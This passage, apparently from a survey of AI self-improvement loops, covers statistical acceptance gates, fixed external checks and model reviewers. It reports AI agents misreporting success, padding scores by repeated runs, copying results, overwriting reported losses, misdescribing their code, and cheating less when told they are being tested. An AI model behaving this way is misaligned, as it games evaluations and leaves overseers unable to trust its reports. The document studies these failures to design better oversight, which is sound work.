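3. If only the new instructions give the right answer, the money grows by half. If only the old ones do, it shrinks by half.
4. The loop accepts the edit as soon as the money reaches 20. If the questions run out first, it rejects the edit.

If the new instructions are no better than the old ones, a win is at most as likely as a loss. Each bet then leaves the player with, on average, at most (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1 times the money they had before it, so they can't expect a profit no matter when they stop. If they had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 units, stopping there would leave them with more than their starting one unit on average, which would be a profit. The new instructions therefore have at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

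Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, which is above 20. With one loss, the edit needs ten wins in total. The size of the bet also determines which improvements the test can detect. With bets of half the money, the money tends to shrink unless the new instructions win more than 63% of the questions that count. An edit that wins 60% is a real improvement, but this test will usually reject it, however many questions it uses. With bets of a fifth, the money would tend to grow for that edit, but would typically take about 150 such questions to reach 20.

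The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so 100 worthless edits could produce five false acceptances. It also assumes that each edit is tested on new questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the limit is no longer guaranteed if the loop reuses questions across rounds or tests only the best of several candidates.

### How large a margin

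In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) measured the downsides of different margins. Their loop edited a prompt for six kinds of math puzzles, starting from one that already scored 78%, so that few real gains were left. Each decision used 300 new questions. For each margin, they ran ten searches of 100 decisions and checked every accepted prompt on 3,000 test questions.

| Required gain | Accepted edits | Accepted edits without gain | Final gain (points) | Searches in which accuracy fell by over 2 points |
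|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 120 | 54 | 3.7 | 7 of 10 |
| One standard error | 39 | 9 | 3.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Two standard errors | 12 | 4 | 1.3 | 0 of 10 |

With a margin of one standard error, the loop kept almost all of the improvement, even though it accepted only 30 useful edits instead of 66. Many of the useful edits it missed probably had tiny effects or only offset harmful edits that the margin also kept out.

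With a margin of two standard errors, the searches lost almost two-thirds of the improvement, and two of the ten accepted no edits. The share of accepted edits without a gain did not fall further, although 12 edits are too few to measure it well. The calculation above gives a similar result, since raising the threshold without taking more measurements rejects useful changes along with worthless ones.

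### Losses that an average hides

A better average can hide new failures. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that edit a document of instructions for their own work. It compares the old and new versions on the same tasks, counting a win for each task solved only with the new version and a loss for each solved only with the old one.

An edit with five wins and three losses raises the average, so keep-if-better accepts it. But if wins and losses were equally likely, an edit would win at least five out of eight 36% of the time, and all eight only 0.4% of the time. SAGE's test accepts an edit with eight wins but not one with five wins and three losses. It can also count each loss more heavily than a win and reject any edit that breaks too many solved tasks.

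Wang and colleagues tried this on five benchmarks with four models. Under keep-if-better, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already solve. SAGE lowered this share in 19 of the 20 combinations, to zero in most of them, and raised the final score by an average of 8.7 points. The paired comparison alone accounted for 6.2 of those points and the statistical test for the rest. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

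Losses can add up when a test compares each change only with the version before it. If a rule allows a category of tasks to lose 5 points per change, ten accepted changes can lower its score by 50 points. Hamm and Zhang therefore compare each category's current score with its starting score or its best score so far.

In loops without a check on categories, the score in at least one category fell by more than 20 points during 13 of 30 searches while the average rose. In one case, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the geometry score from 29% to 8%. None of these losses was visible at the end of the search, so a final test would have missed them all.

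A training loop could use the same comparison. For example, Karpathy's changes raised the average score over CORE's 22 evaluations, and checking each evaluation separately would show whether any score fell.

### From prompts to training runs

PACE, TAME and SAGE test changes to prompts and agents' instructions. Their loops do not train a model, so we cannot use their percentages to predict how often a training loop accepts worthless changes.

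The arithmetic of selection carries over because it requires only noisy scores and repeated choices. The logic of anytime-valid tests and the trade-off between false acceptances and missed gains also carry over.

The main difference is that evidence takes longer to gather in a training loop. A prompt loop can reduce its noise by testing on more questions, each of which takes seconds. In a training loop, more validation text measures one trained model more precisely, but only more training runs reduce seed noise.

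Applying ZayxShawn's test to training would mean training both recipes on the same seed and counting a win for the better one. Accepting a change would take at least eight pairs, or 16 runs. That is 80 minutes with five-minute runs, but four hours or more in the NanoGPT speedrun. The test would also ignore the size of each win. A test that uses the sizes can be much quicker for large gains, since a gain of 3σ is three standard errors after only two runs of each recipe.

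A team must also decide whether to test a trained model or a way of training, a distinction made in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's demonstration, which involved no language model, a program continued training an image classifier with three learning rates and picked the best result. On 25,000 random draws from a separate set of images, the new model was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the new model.

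In the next round, the best candidate was 0.4 points ahead on the images used for selection. On the new draws, it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the gate rejected it. Each test took about half a minute, compared with 70 minutes to train the three candidates. But the test shows only that one saved model is better than another. To show that a learning rate works better in general, the researchers would have to repeat the training with new seeds.

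In *Can Its Own Misses Teach an MLLM to Find Small Brain Metastases?* (2026), a mentor model revises a system that looks for tumors in brain scans. If a revision requires retraining, the procedure compares the old and new versions on the same three random seeds and uses the average difference, because retraining alone can move a single seed's score by several points.

The mentor is not allowed to rerun a rejected revision with new seeds. Without this rule, a worthless change with a 2.3% chance of passing each time would have a 21% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

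### An agent that tunes a spacecraft controller

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) applied statistical checks to a language model that tunes training directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose ten settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, for a small neural network that learns to steer a spacecraft to a meeting point. The score is the spacecraft's average distance in meters from that point at the end of the flight.

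The researchers measured seed noise by training a fixed baseline recipe on ten seeds. The distance averaged 4.04 meters with a standard deviation of 0.26 meters, and they expressed every later gain in multiples of that standard deviation. A recipe passes their gate only if its average over new seeds beats the baseline's average by at least two standard deviations.

After 57 experiments, the best single run ended 0.094 meters from the target. The researchers retrained the two leading recipes on ten new seeds each and chose the more consistent one. That recipe averaged 0.101 meters, 15 units better than the baseline, so seed noise cannot explain the gain.

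Retraining mattered more on a second task, in which the spacecraft had to fly around a forbidden zone. The recipe with the best single score, 0.33, averaged 0.61 when retrained with new seeds. The researchers chose another recipe, which averaged 0.38.

They then took the chosen recipe for the first task and restored each changed setting to its default, one at a time. Five of the changes clearly mattered. The other four (batch size, weight decay, the limit on gradient size and the activation function) seemed to have no effect individually. But restoring all four defaults together raised the average distance from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so the researchers kept those changes.

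Jain and Linares conclude that the four changes matter only in combination. Another explanation is that their unit, seed noise, was too coarse. Their rule treats an effect as absent if it is smaller than half a unit, or 0.13 meters. Even the combined effect of the four changes, 0.091 meters, would have counted as absent. Yet the final recipe varied by only 0.007 meters between seeds. Each change could have contributed a real 0.02 meters without the test detecting it. A team that uses seed noise as a unit should measure it again when the recipe has improved a lot.

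The gate's threshold of two units of seed noise is also stricter than a threshold of two standard errors. With ten runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 units if both recipes are equally noisy, so the gate requires about 4.5 standard errors. A recipe with a real gain of one unit would pass only about 1% of the time, and more runs would make this even less likely. The strictness doesn't matter for a gain of 15 units, but it would rule out most improvements to a well-tuned recipe.

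These checks took about 40 extra training runs on the first task, compared with 57 in the search. They came after the search, so they could not stop the agent from following a lucky result. Jain and Linares also ran the agent only once on each task, so the new seeds show that the chosen recipe is good, but not how reliably the agent would find one.

### The cost of strict gates

*ScienceClaw* (2026), a paper on agents for scientific work, uses a small calculated example to show that a stricter rule accepts fewer ineffective changes but also fewer helpful ones. If a change has no effect, keep-if-better accepts it 17% of the time, and a rule that requires improvement on two test tasks accepts it 1% of the time. If a change has a 50% probability of helping each task and a 10% probability of harming it, keep-if-better accepts it 65% of the time and the stricter rule accepts it 25% of the time.

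A gate misses more real improvements if it has to guard against any false acceptance in a whole search. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu and colleagues divide a total error limit of 5% among all the tests, which allows the first test an error rate of 2.5% and the tenth only 0.045%. In their calculations, the chance of accepting a certain small gain is 29% for a test at the 5% level but 5% for the tenth test.

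Another experiment compared several gates in searches for the best settings of a numerical method. Accepting changes after a quick check led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of searches. The strict gate made none in 2,000 searches, and the final settings solved 77.7% of problems instead of 75.8%, but it needed 8.9 times as many measurements. Testing each change separately at the 5% level did as well as the strict gate with fewer measurements.

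In simulated loops with 100 test items per category, Hamm and Zhang set the margin high enough to guarantee no false acceptances. The gate then accepted only one change in 18,000 searches.

A gate can instead limit the share of accepted changes that are mistakes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) built one for loops that edit an agent's prompts, tools and workflow, in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Each accepted change allows later tests to be more lenient, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. A language model can also make the test more lenient for a change that looks promising, but only before the test begins.

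Under the keep-if-better rule, an average of 45.6% of accepted changes left the agent no better or made it worse. The new gate reduced this share to 2.8% and produced higher final scores than the other statistical gates tested. It relies on an assumption about how much reusing the test tasks biases the scores.

Hu and Tang found less benefit from gates. Their preplanned comparison used Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, with eight searches for each combination of rule and task. With 16 test questions per decision, none of the gates clearly beat keep-if-better. A standard paired test at the 5% level finished 7.4 and 12.3 points behind it on a task of sorting questions by type, where the starting instructions left a lot of room for improvement. ZayxShawn's noisy setup left little to gain, so rejecting almost every change did no harm there.

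Stricter rules did not help, but more test questions did on the sorting task. When Hu and Tang raised the number of questions from 16 to 256 and still used the keep-if-better rule, final accuracy rose by another 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. There was no clear gain on math problems.

The keep-if-better rule, which accepts any change that raises the score, led to overstated gains. When the search used 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. Hu and Tang corrected this bias by testing only the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used. This reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points and took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. A training team can do the same by retraining with the first and last recipes on new seeds and scoring the resulting models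 on data that the search never used.

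## Fixed checks outside the agent, and false reports of success

A statistical gate guards against lucky scores, but it doesn't check whether the score measures the right thing or whether the agent did what it reported. Some developers therefore check these things with ordinary programs that the agent can't change.

### Faster training that must stay the same

*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to train language models faster. Large models train on many GPUs at once, and engineers choose how to divide the model among them, what to keep in memory and what to recompute. These choices determine the throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. In ATTUNE, a coding agent searches for choices that increase throughput, within a fixed budget of GPU-hours.

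Some settings gain speed by changing the training itself. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and one speed setting discards tokens when an expert is full. Another setting, which seems to affect only communication between GPUs, also makes the program add up the adjustments to the weights at lower precision. Neither setting causes an error, so an agent that looked only at speed could keep either one.

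Before each run, the agent writes down which bottleneck it wants to reduce, how the change should do this and how much speed it expects to gain. It changes one setting at a time, or one group of settings that depend on each other. Programs outside the agent then take over:

1. A launcher copies the starting job and changes only the settings under test. It refuses to run the same recipe twice, so after a failure the agent has to change something.
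2. A configuration check compares the new settings with the original ones. It uses the values that will actually take effect, a comparison that nobody made when a linter changed a learning rate before each run. It refuses changes on a list of forbidden ones, which the agent can't edit.
3. A scoring program discards the first steps, when the job is still starting up, and divides the total number of tokens by the total time and the number of GPUs.
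4. A candidate replaces the leader only if it is more than 3% faster, or more than a wider margin where speeds vary a lot.
5. A loss check compares the new recipe's loss at the very first training step with the original's. If they differ by more than 5%, the recipe can't be used.

The scoring rule prevents a few fast steps from hiding slow ones. If one step processes 100 tokens in one second and the next takes four seconds to process another 100, the two speeds average 62.5 tokens per second, but the job has processed 200 tokens in five seconds, or 40 per second.

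The 3% margin excludes most apparent speedups that are due to chance. For one of the models, MiniMax-M2, throughput varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.95%. With that much variation, an equally fast recipe would appear more than 3% faster in only about 1.3% of comparisons between two single runs.

The loss check relies on both recipes starting with the same weights and batch. Before the first update, a legitimate change can alter the loss only through rounding, which moved it by less than 2% in the tests. If the code loads the wrong weights or shifts the labels by one token, the loss changes by more than 150%.

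### What ATTUNE gained

Fan and colleagues tested ATTUNE on four models that they had not used to develop it. The table shows average gains over three searches per method, starting from the strongest public recipe for each model.

| Model | ATTUNE | Best of four other search methods |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 164% | 56% |
| GLM-4.5 | 34% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7% | not tested |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0% | not tested |

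The gains were largest where the public recipe suited the job least. The MiniMax-M2 recipe, for example, was meant for reinforcement learning on twice as many GPUs and kept the optimizer's data in slower memory outside the GPUs. The Llama and Mixtral recipes came from benchmarks already tuned for the same hardware.

The other methods included TPE, the classical algorithm that was competitive with agents on Karpathy's task. Here the agent clearly beat TPE, although it also had a catalog of lessons from earlier searches. On GLM-4.5, the agent's lead over random search is less certain, because one of the three random searches gained 23%, about as much as two of ATTUNE's three searches.

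In Amazon's own training jobs, ATTUNE's recipes averaged 1.7 times the throughput per GPU of recipes tuned by the company's experts, with a maximum of 3.9 times. The loss matched that of the experts' recipes over 100 training steps.

### What the checks caught

Fan and colleagues also ran the configuration and loss checks on cases where they knew the right answer.

| Type of run | Correct verdicts |
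|---|---|
| Legitimate changes | 460 of 460 |
| Forbidden settings and known defects | 29 of 29 |
| Code faults that alter the model's predictions | 5 of 5 |
| Code faults in the loss or the weight updates that barely move the first loss | 0 of 9 |

The 29 refusals are less impressive than they look, because the configuration check refuses whatever is on its list. Nineteen were for the same defect, which agents had run into during 40 further searches. On one model, dividing the layers unevenly among the GPUs loaded some layers with another layer's weights. The researchers added this defect to the list only after the runs, then applied the rule to the results. In one search, the fastest run had this defect, so choosing by speed alone would have selected a broken model.

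The loss check would have caught these 19 even without the list, because the first loss was three to nine times its normal value. Other defects can be caught only with the list. For example, splitting GLM-4.5 into 32 stages halved the part of its loss that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, but left the reported first loss unchanged.

Both checks missed all nine faults in the last row. One fault skipped part of the step in which GPUs combine their adjustments to the weights. The first loss is computed before any adjustment, so it can't reveal this fault. Another fault shifted the mask that determines which tokens count toward the loss. It changed the first loss by 2.0%, about as much as the largest harmless change did, so a limit strict enough to catch it would have rejected good recipes too.

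Looking at later steps doesn't solve the problem. On one model, repeated runs of the same recipe differed by up to 16.5% within four steps. A standard test that compares whole loss curves rejected 151 of 702 comparisons between such repeats, and Fan and colleagues only report its results for people to read. They designed the two checks never to reject a real speedup, and accept that subtle faults will get through. They also trained one new recipe for 1,000 steps. Near the end, its loss differed from the original recipe's by 0.89% on average, while two runs of the new recipe differed from each other by 0.93%.

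In ATTUNE, programs enforce the budget and the loss check, so the agent can't skip them, but it can skip instructions in its prompt. One instruction is that when a promising layout runs out of memory, the agent should retry it with memory-saving settings before giving up. On GLM-4.5, only one of three searches did this for the layout that turned out to be best. That search gained 55%, and the other two gained 22% and 25%. Fan and colleagues plan to move the instructions that do the most harm when ignored into the surrounding programs.

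### AlphaLab's alarm

AlphaLab gives more of this work to a language model. Its supervisor, a separate agent, validates what each phase produces before the next one begins. During the experiments, a program calls the supervisor when more than 40% of recent runs have failed. The supervisor then reads the error logs, looks for a common cause and edits a document of background knowledge that every agent receives. Hogan and colleagues explain that the system records each edit so that someone can undo it.

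The alarm counts failed runs, so it can't respond to a run that finishes with a wrong score. In the campaign where a small model got the conversion to bits per byte wrong, the reported scores ranged from zero to infinity. The model identified the error and recorded it in its playbook, but only after using up its budget. A much simpler alarm, a one-line program that rejects implausible scores, could have exposed the fault early. A model that guesses every byte at random scores 8 bits per byte, and no real model of ordinary text scores zero, so the program could reject values far outside that range. It would not catch a wrong conversion that gave a believable score such as 0.9.

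A steady failure rate below the threshold doesn't reliably trigger the alarm either. In GPT-5.2's campaign, 38% of experiments failed, mainly because the model wrote code for an outdated version of the PyTorch library, a problem with a simple remedy. Chance partly determines whether the alarm goes off at that failure rate. If it checked ten runs at a time, and each failed independently with a probability of 38%, five or more would fail in about 32% of groups.

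The supervisor's edit is also advice that nobody has tested. If its diagnosis is wrong, the error reaches every agent in the campaign.

### Eight claims without evidence

Few research agents have an independent check inside their loop. Of the nine systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues that run the whole loop themselves, only one had a check validated by someone outside, and that system predates language-model agents.

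Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested what happens when an agent judges its own success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, worked on eight small tasks, such as training an image model on a little data. One version of the system relied on prompts telling the agent to reflect on and criticize its work. In that version, the agent reported success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of these claims.

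EviBound adds two gates. Before a task runs, the agent must list the evidence that will prove success: an identifier for the run, the measurements with their allowed ranges, and the files it will produce. The first gate rejects lists with missing entries or placeholders such as "to be generated", and three agents must approve the rest. After the run, the second gate looks it up in MLflow, a database that records experiments, and checks that the run exists and finished, that the files are there, and that any required measurements are within range.

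With both gates, seven of the eight tasks passed and the first gate blocked the other. The eight tasks took 26 minutes, compared with 24 for the prompt-only version.

The "zero out of eight" result is weaker evidence of lying than it seems. Recording runs in MLflow was optional in the version without gates, so the agent may have done some of the work without recording it. Chen also ran each version only once, and an agent may create a record in one run and omit it in the next.

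The first gate prevented wasted runs and helped the agent finish more tasks, but Chen's results don't show that it was needed to keep false claims out of reports. In a third version with only the second gate, Chen counts two of the eight tasks as false claims and concludes that both gates are necessary. However, the second gate had rejected both claims, so neither would have reached a report.

In one of those two tasks, the agent promised eight measurements, but its code recorded only five. When the first gate was active, it rejected the plan, and the agent passed by cutting its list to five. That may have been sensible, but it shows that an agent can pass by promising less. EviBound even sends the agent back to revise its criteria if a measurement falls outside the allowed range. In ATTUNE, by contrast, the agent cannot set or change the 5% limit.

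EviBound's two gates test whether evidence exists, not whether it is correct. The agent writes the code that records the measurements, so a loss computed with the wrong formula passes if it falls within the range.

### Fishing for a better score

A record of every run makes another kind of false report easier to detect. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

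Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. At equal training time, and excluding the gain that came from breaking the rules, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model reported one.

Both models raised their scores by repeating almost identical runs, which could make a useless method look good by luck. In the transcripts, both recognized this problem and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how deliberate this was.

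The write-ups also gave long explanations of mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely mentioned the existing work they were based on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher with a method derived from the human one, which was probably in its training data, but it didn't mention the source.

ATTUNE's launcher would have blocked exact repeats but not runs with a trivial change. A better remedy is to have a program retrain the submitted method on new seeds and report only that score, as Prime Intellect did with its eight-run check. This would have removed the false gain from the reported scores, but someone who knew the earlier work would still have had to check the claims of novelty.

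### Methods that nobody checked

An agent can also report a false success because it never looked for its own mistakes. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The researchers chose the result, the tolerance and the budget in advance. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each of the 400 attempts from the logs and saved outputs, and treated the agent's report as an unverified claim.

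The agents claimed 128 successes, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer successes (19) than the grader credited it with (27). The grader's counts are approximate because its verdicts agreed well but not perfectly with those of human graders (an F1 score of 0.82).

In 76 attempts, the agent followed the paper faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. The cause may have been the agent's own error, a different seed or different hardware. The agents' most common procedural mistake was to write the method themselves without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. They did this in 63 attempts, 38 of which involved papers with no author-released code.

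Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so the agents had plenty of time left for such checks. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they compared its result with a number in the paper before running the full experiment.

Small trial runs made less difference, occurring in 62% of the successful attempts and 49% of the failed ones. A trial run shows that the code doesn't crash, but comparing its output with a known number can show that it computes the wrong thing. A training loop could include the same check by requiring any rewritten code to reproduce the incumbent's score before the agent uses it to test new ideas. RECLAIM did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often those models fail.

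### How often agents cheat

A check that the agent can edit would still help a careless agent, but an agent that cheats could edit the check instead of improving its work. In nine RECLAIM attempts, the agent reported a number it had found in the authors' files instead of producing the number itself. In Saponati's test with a broken scoring function, two models overwrote the reported loss with ever lower values.

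How often agents cheat varies widely between models and tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests in which agents could take a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Almost all of Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in two of the test environments. A low average may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model will cheat on a team's own task.

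On one of the tasks, peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model behaved much the same whether or not it was told about the test, but the newer one cheated far less when it was told. If that holds more generally, tests will make such models look more honest than they are in ordinary work. These are tentative results from a few days of research, and the comparison covers a single task.

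Fable 5.2 also described some of its solutions falsely, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. The differences affected what the code did. A reviewer who read only the description would have missed this. At first, peralice thought the graders' warnings were mistakes.

A program outside the agent's reach works the same way whether or not the agent believes it is being tested. ATTUNE's evaluation kept its agents in a sandbox where the rules, the data and the model's starting weights were read-only. The agents could start jobs only through a separate program that inspected each request. In 36 searches, these barriers blocked every request for files or jobs outside the agent's own search.

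### Where fixed checks fall short

A metric that the agent can't tamper with may still be the wrong one to maximize. ATTUNE maximizes throughput per GPU, which is a good measure of cost but not of how soon a job will finish. In the production job with the 3.9-fold gain, the new recipe ran on half as many GPUs, so total throughput only doubled. A recipe that was twice as fast per GPU but ran on a quarter of the GPUs would double the score, yet training the model would take twice as long.

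A score can also be measured correctly under test conditions that don't match real use. ATTUNE tuned several of NVIDIA's benchmark recipes on artificial tokens spread evenly among the experts. The programs correctly measured a 7% gain for one of these recipes, but when Fan and colleagues trained with it on real text, it ran out of memory, and they had to switch to a setting that saves memory by recomputing more.

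A fixed check can look only for faults that someone has anticipated. ATTUNE's configuration check sorts changes into forbidden, permitted and unknown. Unknown changes go on to the loss check, and the final report lists them for a person to review. Refusing them all would be safer, but it would take away much of the agent's freedom to find settings that other tuners leave out.

None of these programs checks the agent's explanations. In one search on GLM-4.5, the agent rearranged the experts so that tokens no longer had to travel between machines. The speed stayed about the same, and the agent concluded that the placement of the experts didn't matter. After another change made training much faster, the agent moved the experts back, and the job ran about 38% slower. The first measurement was right, but the conclusion held only while something else was slowing the job down.

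In that search, the agent discovered its mistake. Other mistakes went into ATTUNE's catalog of lessons, where later agents read them as general rules. Fan and colleagues compared 155 lessons from the catalog with the records of the original runs and found that only 71 were correct as general rules and 31 were wrong. In one search on GLM-4.5, the agent followed a wrong lesson and never reached the best layout. A person must now review each new lesson before it enters the catalog.

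## A second model as the check

In many loops, a second language model, rather than a person, reviews an agent's work. The second model is faster than a person and can read every log, but it adds protection only if it catches faults that the first model missed.

Suppose an author model misses 20% of the faults in its code, and a reviewer model also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults get past both. If the reviewer misses half of what the author missed, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% get past both.

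The reviewer's overall error rate doesn't show this difference. Out of 100 faults, the reviewer could miss 10 of the 20 that the author missed and 10 of the 80 that the author caught. Its error rate would still be 20%, but 10 faults would pass both models. A weaker reviewer can be the better choice if its misses are independent of the author's. If it misses 40% of all faults, only 8 of the 100 pass both.

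### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same error.

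Later tests show similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

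Shared wrong answers are only indirect evidence that two models will overlook the same faults in a review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Of the errors found by at least one of two separate Opus sessions, 52% were found by both. For an Opus session and a GPT-5.4 session, the overlap was 46%.

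In the first set of runs, Opus found 56 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. At least part of the excess arises because some errors are harder than others for any reviewer to find.

One review each by Opus and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, and two Opus reviews found 64. The difference may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit from using a different model, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair (76 and 82 of 145 errors). The comparison may also underrate Opus, because the material was in Korean, most of Opus's reviews in that set were in English, and the scoring program matched keywords.

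### Models that review their own work

In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. This no longer holds for every model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one.

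| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably without outside evidence, but its review made Opus's work worse. Vasudev and colleagues' break-even rule explains why the review hurt Opus. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of Opus's failures and broke 12% of its successes, so its review would have helped only if Opus had failed more than 29% of the problems, and Opus failed 9%.

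Some of the gains may have little to do with finding bugs. In one case counted as a fix, Opus only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grading program from reading GPT-5.5's solution.

Self-review is also biased when a model has to rank its own work against someone else's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. The bias appeared even when the models didn't know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced it by only about 8%. The models seem to favor answers that resemble what they would write.

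*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models also favor others from the same family, but warns that in simple comparisons, a preference for better answers can look like bias. A judge can also be too generous without favoring any particular model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

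In a training loop, self-preference can't change a validation score that a program computes, but it matters when a model chooses between plans, explanations or write-ups.

### Reviewers of research papers

Automated paper reviewers judge write-ups, usually without seeing the experiments behind them. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that models scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did, and were about equally confident whether or not their scores were far off.

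In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether model reviewers favor papers written by models. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same topic as each one. The DeepSeek models predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

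| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | Model-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% |

People disagreed with these verdicts. Li and colleagues selected the 15 pairs in which the reviewers had most favored the model-written paper and showed them to annotators who didn't know which paper a model had written. The annotators preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgments and the model's in 33%. These were the most extreme pairs, so the percentages don't measure how often people and models disagree overall.

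All three reviewers accepted more than half of the papers with invented results. No reader can reliably tell from a plausible table of results whether anyone ran the experiments, so a reviewer that sees only the write-up is a poor check on an automated researcher.

The same reviewers gave lower scores to papers about models' failures and risks than to papers on new methods, even when people had rated the two equally. A reviewer with this tendency could steer a research loop away from reporting what did not work.

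### Logs, code and tests

Reviewers do much better when they can see the underlying records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) had a model look for four kinds of flaw in automated research, including selecting favorable results after the fact. The model did about as well as guessing when it saw only the finished research paper, but it was significantly more accurate for all four with the logs and code, because it could compare the reported result with everything the agent had tried. Logs would also reveal the repeated runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its write-up for Epoch AI, and they helped RECLAIM's grader reject unsupported claims of success.

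A different model can also catch more faults in code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models reviewed scientific code without seeing the scientists' numerical tests that determined whether it was correct. A reviewer from another company had a detection rate 46.9 percentage points higher than the model that had written the code.

Part of this lead came from a greater tendency to flag code, whether or not it was faulty. After eight readings of each piece of code, the outside reviewer flagged 88% of the faulty code but also 69% of the correct code. With a reworded task and a single reading, it flagged 62% of the faulty code and 20% of the correct code. The author's own model flagged no more than 27% of the correct code in either version.

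A model that can run the code it reviews may still not test it usefully. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and could run them. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running the fix can show that it works, but not that the original program was broken.

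*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that tests a model writes can share its blind spots. It cites a study in which model-written tests mostly targeted errors typical of models and neglected those typical of people. Fresh data or a known result gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on either model's understanding of the task.

In *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system at Alibaba edits the prompts and skills of an agent that answers questions about sports. Before release, every edit has to pass an independent audit of its text and a replay that compares the agent's behavior with and without the edit. The agent's overall score rose by 10.8 points over 30 rounds, but this total doesn't show how much the audit contributed.

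### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

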